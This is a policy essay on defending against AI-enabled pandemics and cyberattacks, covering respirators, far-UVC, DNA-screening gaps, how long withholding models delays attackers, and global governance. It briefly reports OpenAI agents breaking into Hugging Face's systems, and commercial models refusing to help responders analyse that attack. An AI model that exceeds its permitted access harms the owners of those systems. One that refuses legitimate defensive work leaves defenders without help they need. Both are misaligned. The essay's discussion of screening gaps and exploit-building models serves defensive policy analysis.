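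Several partial defences can together bring R below 1. Suppose R is 3, cleaner air halves transmission, and masks block 40 per cent of what remains. R is then 3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. If an attacker infected 1,000 people at several airports, those people would infect 900 others, who would infect 810, and the outbreak would end after about 10,000 infections. Without the defences, the tenth round of transmission alone would infect about 59 million people. Attacking many places at once increases the number of people infected at the start, but it does not by itself increase R.

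The defences also have to work where people infect one another. If 40 per cent of infections happen at home, lamps that stopped every infection elsewhere would still leave R at 1.2.

### Respirators

A powered air-purifying respirator uses a battery-driven pump to blow filtered air into a mask. Esvelt estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus. A respirator in perfect condition, worn correctly, would reduce that to between one and six. He suggests adding germicidal lights to deal with the rest. The wearer could still become infected by touching the outside of the mask while taking it off.

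Only some people would need this equipment to keep society running. Esvelt estimates that just over 10 per cent of Americans work in health care, critical manufacturing, policing or the supply of food, water and energy. He expects it would cost less than $300 per worker to stockpile equipment for a seventh of the population and arrange its delivery. At $300 per worker, the total for the United States would be about $15 billion.

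The stockpile would have to reach workers within days of a warning, so someone would have to buy it in advance. Esvelt thinks governments may be the only buyers able to afford enough. He also wants a better respirator than those on sale when he wrote, one that people could drink through, wear for long periods and trust during a pandemic that killed most of those infected. He thinks developing it would take careful engineering but probably no scientific breakthrough.

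People also have to wear the masks. In a trial covering 600 villages in Bangladesh, published in 2022, Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that free masks and a promotion campaign raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent. In villages that received surgical masks, confirmed symptomatic Covid-19 infections fell by about 11 per cent. These were cheap masks that most villagers still did not wear properly, so the result is a poor guide to what good respirators could do for essential workers. But it shows that a whole population can get much less protection than a mask's laboratory performance suggests.

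### Cleaner air and germicidal light

Ventilation, filters and germicidal lamps protect people without requiring them to do anything. Airliners replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour when the ventilation is running, and Esvelt reports that passengers were considerably safer from Covid-19 in the cabin than in other indoor spaces. Bringing an ordinary building up to that standard is expensive and often noisy.

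Far-UVC light, which has a wavelength of roughly 200 to 230 nanometres, might do the same job more cheaply. It damages viruses and bacteria in the air and on surfaces. Conventional germicidal ultraviolet light can harm skin and eyes, but proteins absorb far-UVC so strongly that it barely gets past the outer layer of dead skin or the film of tears over the eye.

According to Esvelt, each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre of far-UVC light removes about 90 per cent of the pathogens present. In 2022 an American industrial hygiene body set a daily skin limit of 478 millijoules per square centimetre. Spread over eight hours, that dose would remove 90 per cent of airborne pathogens every minute or two. An international commission's limit was 23 millijoules, so the same reduction would take about 20 times as long.

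Neither limit allows enough light to protect two people talking face to face. Esvelt estimates that this would take about 1 millijoule per square centimetre every second, which over an eight-hour day adds up to 60 times the American daily limit. He suggests LEDs that switch to full strength only when someone speaks, coughs or sneezes, which would greatly reduce the total dose.

The early safety results are encouraging. Hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of exposure at doses close to the American limit. But few such studies had been done, and Esvelt called for more work on eyes, open wounds and the bacteria that live on human skin. Very strong far-UVC can also produce ozone, which is harmful to breathe.

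Lamps that kill germs in a test chamber may not prevent illness. When Esvelt wrote, nobody had tested how well far-UVC reduced transmission between people. In 2025, Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues reported a trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the common areas of Australian care homes. They found no statistically significant fall in respiratory infections in their main analysis, although a secondary analysis suggested a modest benefit. The lamps could not stop infections elsewhere in the homes, the same problem as in the example of transmission at home.

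Far-UVC fixtures cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres in 2022, according to Esvelt. He estimates that infectious disease costs American employers about $2,000 per worker each year. If each worker has ten square metres of space, the lamps would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker a year, so they would have to prevent half to all of those losses to pay for themselves. LEDs could be much cheaper, but their efficiency would first have to rise about fiftyfold. Fitting lamps in most shared buildings would probably take years, so the work would have to be finished before an attack.

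### Early warning, vaccines and drugs

Most disease tests detect a particular pathogen. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater or filtered air, and software then searches for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. This method could therefore detect a newly discovered pathogen that no existing test targets, but only after people had begun to catch it.

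Esvelt estimated that a global system to monitor people and the environment for pathogens would cost about $2 billion a year, and that monitoring only air travellers might cost tens or hundreds of millions. The United States began sampling arriving travellers for Covid-19 variants in 2021 and later began sampling aircraft wastewater too. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, has since published work on indoor air sampling and on how best to detect a pathogen that spreads unnoticed.

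The value of a warning depends on how sensitive the detection system is. If infections double every three days, a system that raises the alarm when one person in 10,000 has been infected would give about 20 more days' notice than one that raises it at one in 100. That could be enough time to distribute respirators already in a warehouse, but not to design and manufacture them. Officials might also have to act before they know whether the organism is dangerous.

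Vaccines are much slower. Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to win approval. Governments now aim for 100 days, but Esvelt points out that the omicron variant infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of being sequenced. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a virus released at several airports would spread even faster.

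Governments could stockpile drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Esvelt supports developing them but does not rely on them, because a capable attacker could look for a pathogen that they do not stop. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine after decades of work. These drugs and vaccines could still save many lives in a natural epidemic or an unsophisticated attack, and the United States and other countries already know how to pay for them.

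### Software

Unlike doctors, defenders of software can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's claim that its Big Sleep agent helped stop attackers from exploiting a previously unknown flaw in 2025. The US defence research agency DARPA is also funding tools to translate old programs into a language that prevents many common memory errors.

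Google has shown that this kind of change can work on a large scale. In 2024 it reported that memory errors had fallen to 24 per cent of Android's security vulnerabilities, from 76 per cent in 2019, after its programmers began writing most new code in safer languages. But a repair protects only the machines that receive it. Hospitals and factories often run old equipment that is hard to update, and attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw in machines that lack it.

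### What happens when both sides invest more?

AI may help both attackers and defenders, so the result depends on who gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled this for ground invasions and for cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. They found that extra investment favours the attacker when both sides invest little, but favours the defender once both invest enough.

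As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find any given flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

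At first, better tools mainly help the attacker find gaps in the defence, but later the defender has found almost all of them, leaving few for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest this pattern could help predict the effects of AI systems that scale up existing capabilities. A society would still have to survive the dangerous period before the defender gains the advantage, and that advantage would disappear if programmers kept adding new flaws or took too long to repair old ones.

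This is harder to apply to biology. Nobody can repair every weakness in the human body, and there is no fixed number of possible pathogens to find. Defenders who develop a vaccine for each pathogen could therefore remain permanently behind. Clean air is closer to the favourable case, because it blocks one route of infection for many pathogens, including some that nobody has discovered.

Bengio and colleagues report that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. They base this on one study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND. The study identifies broad asymmetries between attack and defence but does not measure which side would win. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* quotes a similar view from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, though he thinks it "conceivable" that better technology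 could eventually favour defence.

### What is being built?

In May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers sponsored access to its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, and helps them launch defensive tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists early detection, epidemic modelling and DNA screening among the intended uses. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is developing software that screens DNA orders by their likely function. Qualified groups in any country can apply.

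OpenAI also gave some government laboratories and public health organisations access to the model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how the model could help it design medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is working towards the 100-day target. OpenAI has announced these groups' plans but has not yet announced any results. Better models may shorten the design stage, but they will do less to speed up clinical trials or put air filters in schools.

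Other private money is available. Buterin's essay inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to create a programme for defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours. Bengio and colleagues report that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include making society more resilient to AI, and that a British government programme offers up to £4 million in total. They consider known spending on resilience small compared with investment in AI, and they find little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI risks.

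Governments spend far more than that on biological defence generally, but much of it goes to medicine. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on pandemic preparedness, more than two-thirds of it on biomedicine. Congress did not fund the plan on that scale. For the 2024 fiscal year it provided about $2.8 billion for the main federal programmes that develop, buy and stockpile medical countermeasures. Britain said in 2023 that it was spending about £1.5 billion a year on biological security.

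Support can also disappear between emergencies. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA technology lets scientists design a vaccine within a day. A defence that depends on continuous funding is less reliable than a lamp or filter that a building owner keeps running for its everyday benefits.

### Where defences fall short

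Even perfect protection from airborne disease would do nothing against Bostrom's "easy nukes". A new weapon could also damage crops or wild species, which respirators cannot protect. Keeping all discovery open would require defences against dangers that nobody has identified, and some may have no affordable defence. Buterin does not rely on defence alone either, and discusses a way to shut down 90 to 99 per cent of the world's available computing power for a year or two in an AI emergency.

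Defensive research can also help attackers. Esvelt criticises programmes that collect animal viruses, identify those most likely to cause a pandemic and publish the results so that others can prepare. He estimates that they would kill a hundred times as many people as they save, because most of the viruses would never have spread to humans naturally. That figure depends heavily on how likely he thinks misuse is, but the concern does not depend on the exact number. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) similarly warns that AI can improve the detection of attacks but also enable more sophisticated weapons.

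Defences that do not require anyone to study a particular weapon are less likely to help attackers. Improving a respirator teaches them very little, whereas testing a vaccine against possible future viruses may require working out what those viruses would look like. A government that wants to keep research open therefore has good reason to fund respirators, air cleaning and general early warning first. Edward You, a former FBI biosecurity specialist, argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that how AI can expand biosecurity solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats.

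Protection will not reach everyone equally. By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine, but only about one in ten people in low-income countries had. Lamps and ventilation would probably appear first in expensive offices, while people in crowded homes and workplaces remained exposed. This gap is unfair and can keep R above one for a whole city. Public money would achieve more if it went first to places where many people share poor air and the owners cannot afford to improve it.

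Defence is usually much less intrusive than surveillance, but some defences collect information about people. Esvelt proposes a phone app that would warn users when an infection was a few social contacts away. The phones would keep encrypted records of contacts, and the system would stay off until a pandemic began. Singapore's experience shows why people might still distrust it. Ministers there had said that data from the national contact-tracing programme would be used only to trace infections, but in January 2021 the government acknowledged that police could obtain it for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited that access to serious crimes.

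Esvelt's speech-activated lamps would need sensors in offices, classrooms and other shared rooms. A simple sensor could measure sound and switch on the light without recording anything, but a manufacturer could just as easily install a microphone connected to the internet. Building owners could avoid that risk by buying lamps that work offline, or by using ordinary filters and ventilation, which don't need to detect speech.

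## How much time does withholding a capability buy?

Withholding a dangerous capability gives defenders time only until someone publishes a comparable model, so the value of withholding it depends on what they can finish before then.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. It begins when the leading models make clear what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when models with that ability are widely available. She wants governments to use it for work such as stockpiling protective equipment and helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security.

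Toner argues against trying to withhold a capability forever, because an attacker needs only a fixed level of ability and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. She imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Ordinary soil contains a little uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The controls would become more invasive and less effective over time.

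Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is a buffer. In their model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing and how much performance each dollar buys. As efficiency improves, small developers can afford capabilities that only large ones could before, while large developers can reach new capabilities. The biggest spenders therefore usually discover a capability first. Training an image classifier to a particular accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If the cost of a dangerous capability fell at the same rate, one that took $100 million to develop would cost about $500,000 four years later.

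Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large budget even at the start. Pilz and colleagues point out that training the protein-prediction program AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small group could therefore build a specialised biological tool before any large developer had warned of the danger. A large developer can also shorten the buffer by publishing its model's weights or letting someone steal them.

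Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. When she wrote, OpenAI had said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. Nobody can give such a specific warning about a weapon that nobody has thought of, so the best use of the buffer against destructive discovery is to build defences that work against many dangers.

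### How long the buffer lasts

The usual measure of the time gained is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at four months between January and May 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months on simulated hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

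Newer figures do not show a steady trend. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reported on Epoch AI's own cyber index, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated on 3 December that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

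The true gap could be longer, because developers may train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as the public ones show. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have underestimated them. AISI also tested only cyber skills and warns against applying its results to other fields, including biology.

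Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. The developer of Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, recommends using at least 64 specialised chips. But smaller models catch up quickly. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that the model size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A well-funded group might therefore have to wait a few months for a capability, and someone with a good home computer about a year.

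Toner also warns that new techniques could suddenly make already public models more dangerous. GLM-5.3 is a partial example. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could attempt something similar.

### What can be finished in time

Software companies can repair flaws quickly, but users then have to install the repairs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who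 are slow to update.

| Preparation | Time needed | Does it fit into four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing known flaws in a well-staffed software project | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Getting the repairs onto users' machines | Up to several months, and longer for old hospital or factory equipment | Partly |
| Replacing the US rules on DNA orders | 18 months from the presidential order to the new policy, and 29 months until it is in full force | No |
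| Approving a vaccine | About 11 months for Covid-19, with a target of 100 days in future | Only if governments meet the target |
| Refitting most shared buildings with cleaner air | Probably years | No |

The vaccine row is more optimistic than it looks because the 100 days begin only once scientists identify the new pathogen, which may be after the attack. Governments could still build factories during the buffer.

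Attackers can also exploit the delay between publishing a software fix and delivering it to users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Withholding a stronger model would not have prevented this, so software makers also need to shorten that delay.

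### A model of who is delayed

Withholding a model delays defenders as well as attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the effect on three groups:

- **Sophisticated attackers**, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy its abilities or find a substitute.
- **Opportunistic attackers** use whatever is easy to get.
- **Defenders** include the many people and organisations that maintain software, often with little money.

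The developer can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before releasing it, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with almost none. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards but that many opportunistic attackers will not.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so they wait 1/λ years on average. Commey's starting assumptions set the rate at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 39 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would still have no substitute. Immediate release would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers, but it would also help nearly all opportunistic attackers, who rarely find substitutes on their own.

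The simplest version of the model has a threshold at which release becomes better than control. Let H be the total harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the start. Let N be the net value of release if those attackers are ignored, meaning the benefits to defenders and everyone else minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. If N is positive but smaller than H, Commey's formula simplifies to

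λ* = ρ(H − N)/N

where ρ is the rate at which the model discounts the future, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. Release is better if sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than λ*, because control would then protect against them only briefly.

Suppose H is 100 and release would bring other benefits worth 50.

| Cost of opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses | N | Release is better if sophisticated attackers' average wait for a substitute is shorter than |
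|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.9 years |
| 30 | 20 | 8.6 months |
| 40 | 10 | 3.8 months |
| 50 or more | 0 or less | No threshold: control is at least as good at any speed |

Severe misuse by amateurs can therefore justify withholding a model even if every hostile state already has an equivalent. Irreversible losses can also justify it, and they matter because nobody can recall published weights. For a model that could help an amateur kill millions of people, these harms could easily exceed the benefits. If N were greater than H, release would be better no matter how slowly attackers found substitutes.

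A head start for defenders works only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With a four-month head start and an attacker rate of 0.95, the chance is 91 per cent if deployment takes a month on average, but 7 per cent if it takes four years. So the same head start could be valuable for repairing browsers but nearly useless for refitting buildings.

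In the fuller version of Commey's model, a head start of 1.72 years does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards under the starting assumptions. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. It is also several times the measured open-weight lag, so a single developer could not count on keeping such a lead.

All the values in these calculations are assumptions. Nobody has measured how long either group takes to find an adequate substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, or how much harm newly enabled amateurs would do. Commey also lacks data on how much extra defensive work broad access produces and how often safeguards block legitimate defenders. Controlled access was best in 18 per cent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The share was 8 per cent with narrower ranges of assumptions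 and 32 per cent with wider ones, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often control would be best in reality.

Commey acknowledges that the model also assumes attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But a new open-weight AI model reaches both groups on the same day. A hospital will still usually take longer than a criminal group to put it to use.

### The defender-first releases of 2026

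In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Recipients included 13 large American firms, such as Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, according to a post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The post summarises a paper that compared the 13 with 267 Chinese technology firms, which were not allowed to use the model. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws, but the gain was only about 40 per cent when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the recipients, so they may have differed from the other firms in ways that affected the result. The paper also didn't count how many flaws were repaired.

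Mozilla's record gives better evidence of repairs. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, discusses a release that fixed 271 flaws found in Mozilla's first evaluation of Claude Mythos. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But it also credits better methods for directing AI models, so the new model does not explain the whole improvement. Extra money may have helped elsewhere. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of a June analysis by Epoch AI, spending rose sharply during Glasswing, which makes the model's own contribution to finding flaws hard to judge.

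OpenAI's Daybreak programme has one tier for defenders and another, Daybreak Red, for specialists who test systems by attacking them. In November OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers a model called GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, seven months after Mozilla's burst of repairs. OpenAI also used it to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. That search cost $1.2 million and produced patches for 948 potential issues, about $1,300 per issue. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who patched them.

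These programmes left out many people who had systems to defend. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak's defender tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a similar problem in July after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey suggests arranging emergency access for known responders in advance, or having responders keep a vetted model ready on their own machines.

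Open-weight developers can also give defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing its weights. That may be enough time to find and repair some serious flaws, but not to update the software at every hospital.

The restricted programmes' technical lead may already be small. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that the testing company Vals had models attack simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model.

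By late October, even some supporters of open models were worried. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". Lambert sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that people were working to repair the damage, but he expects the number of discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. The six-month head start had led to many repairs, but it was not long enough to secure the software that everyone depends on. In the essay *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn credits both companies with doing a lot of good before comparable open models arrived.

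### The case for open release

Open models let defenders work without asking a company's permission or sending it confidential data, and no provider can withdraw the model during an emergency. They also let far more people look for flaws in the software they know best. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more.

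*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that withholding also becomes harder as the number of capable developers grows. It recommends putting more effort into reducing the harm that widely available AI can do. Once a model's weights are public, AI has no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium. Nuclear controls could rely on that scarcity and still required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes.

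The Next Web also quotes Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, who thinks Delangue overstates the benefits. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, he says, but a hospital cannot. Open release gives both of them the model immediately, and the hospital may have nobody who knows how to use it.

The case for openness is strongest in software, where the model that finds a flaw can also help repair it. A publicly released biological model might help someone find a new pathogen in weeks, but others using it could not replace the air systems in every school in that time. Defenders would also find it harder to use a period of private access before release in biology, because searching for new pathogens, unlike searching for software flaws, can add to the danger faster than anyone can reduce it.

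## Do these responses require global governance?

A country that withholds a dangerous AI model gains little if a company elsewhere publishes one just as capable. Most other controls have the same weakness, because customers, machines and viruses cross borders.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that could start a pandemic and kill billions if used once. If every country except one monitored its residents well enough to stop all attempts, an attacker could work in the remaining country, and the pandemic would spread to the others. That country might be well run and have respectable reasons for refusing such monitoring, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom still compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He concludes that the world would need some way to compel every state to act.

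Self-interest may not be enough, because a small country suffers only a small part of the harm it could prevent. Suppose a country with a thousandth of the world's population could spend $10 million a year on checks that prevent an average of $1 billion a year in losses worldwide. Its share of the benefit would be about $1 million. It would lose money by acting, even though the world would gain a hundred times the cost.

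The argument for global governance is much weaker if no single attack could devastate the world. Closing nine of ten routes to a weapon that kills thousands would save many lives, even if the tenth stayed open. A state can also do a lot to protect itself from weapons whose effects stay local.

### How countries' efforts combine

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems by how countries' efforts combine. In a weakest-link problem, the country that does least determines how well everyone is protected. Smallpox eradication was like this, because the virus could have spread again from any country where it survived. In an aggregate-effort problem, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, the result depends on the total effort, so one country can make up for another that does less. In a single-best-effort problem, such as deflecting an asteroid, one capable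 country can protect everyone.

Restrictions on dangerous tools are close to weakest-link problems, because one company can publish an AI model for the whole world and one lax supplier can post DNA to many countries. Much defence is closer to an aggregate-effort problem. Suppose a virus with an R of 1.8 threatens ten regions of equal size, and nine of them install air filters that halve transmission. In those nine, R falls to 0.9, and each infected traveller from the tenth region would start a chain averaging ten infections, including the traveller's own. Nine-tenths of the world's people would avoid a full epidemic. If the nine regions had screened DNA orders instead, an attacker who knew about the gap would have ordered from the tenth, and nobody would be safer.

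Inventing a countermeasure depends on the single best effort. One country can develop a vaccine, or repair a program that everyone uses, without anyone else's agreement, though each country may wait for another to pay for the invention. Distributing the vaccine or installing the repair again depends on aggregate effort.

### When a refused customer tries elsewhere

DNA screening is a pure weakest-link problem only if refused customers can find a lax supplier without any difficulty. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that companies compile their lists of dangerous sequences separately, so a customer could send the same order to several companies in the hope that one will not flag it.

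Suppose 90 per cent of suppliers screen and never miss a dangerous order, while the other 10 per cent sell to anyone. The buyer cannot tell them apart and picks one at random each time. After each refusal, there is a probability r that the search ends, because the police arrive, the money runs out or the buyer gives up. Each attempt then has a 0.1 chance of success and a 0.9r chance of ending the search, and otherwise the buyer tries again. The chance of eventual success is

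0.1/(0.1 + 0.9r)

| Chance that a refusal ends the search | Buyer's chance of success if 90% of suppliers screen | Buyer's chance of success if 99% screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% |

If buyers can search, without effort or risk, for a supplier that does not screen, screening gives no protection, whether 90 or 99 per cent of suppliers take part. If every refusal leads to an arrest, screening keeps its full 90 or 99 per cent protection. Countries that already screen can make searching harder or riskier by sharing reports of refused orders, without waiting for the rest of the world. But sharing refusals would do nothing against a buyer who knows which suppliers do not screen, because that buyer can skip the search.

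### Synthesis rules outside the United States

Other governments besides the United States are moving towards compulsory screening, but few of them have drafted a law. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Hopkins and Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes the main rules and proposals.

| Place | What it asks of DNA suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Screening by everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA there, with audits and fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
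| United Kingdom | Checks on orders and customers | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Compulsory screening, with details left to a regulator | A bill that has stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national requirement | Some large companies screen voluntarily |

The European proposal has the strongest penalties. A company with worldwide revenue of €100 million could face a fine of €5 million, compared with the $1,000 civil penalty in the California bill. The European proposal would also require benchtop synthesisers to include screening.

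China matters most among the countries without a rule. It has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. Several of the largest, including BGI and GenScript, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and have committed to screening. ChinaTalk also reports that companies with roughly 80 per cent of global capacity screen voluntarily. That figure seems to come from the consortium's own 2017 estimate, which the Arms Control Association cites, so it is old and comes from the industry.

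A count of companies is much less reassuring. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures may be right, because other providers may screen without advertising it and a few large companies could account for most of the capacity. But an attacker needs only one supplier, so the number of companies that don't screen matters more than their market share. Consortium membership doesn't guarantee good screening either, since nearly all the members tested in 2024 also sent the fragments.

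Zakaria and colleagues find that countries without screening rules have often never considered screening, rather than rejected it. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. Zakaria and colleagues warn that small suppliers may not take part if rich countries make advanced screening a condition of doing so, and recommend starting with basic sequence checks, simple identity checks and record-keeping. A free screening tool from IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, could help. IBBIS chose to be based in Switzerland partly so that suppliers would not see the tool as belonging to any one national system.

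American buyers can also put pressure on foreign suppliers. Hopkins estimates that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of synthetic DNA purchases, and that American screening requirements could plausibly reduce risk from about half of orders worldwide, because foreign companies would have to screen to keep their American customers. The November policy will have less effect than that, since it covers only customers with federal funding. Market pressure is also weakest on the suppliers that matter most. A small company with no American customers would lose no business by ignoring American rules, and a foreign company could screen only its American orders unless certification covers all its sales.

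A country may have good reasons to screen even without pressure. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that each £1 Britain spends on screening would avert £3.50 in losses, according to ChinaTalk. If so, a country of Britain's size could gain by acting alone. The estimate would be too high, though, if many refused buyers ordered from abroad.

### What treaties and summits have achieved

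The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that visits would not reliably detect violations and could expose companies' secrets. Structured transparency might now reduce the risk of exposure, but it would not help find an undeclared laboratory.

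The convention mainly governs states. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, deals more directly with private attackers. It already legally obliges every state to have and enforce laws that stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But it does not specify what DNA suppliers or cloud labs must do, and the committee that reviews national reports cannot punish states that do little.

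In the newest diplomatic effort, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the first exchange was due by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the two governments' shared concerns include people using AI to help build biological weapons. It also quotes Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, who asks what will count as an "incident". The channel could let one government warn the other about a dangerous buyer or a new pathogen, unless the term is defined narrowly, for example to cover only hacking.

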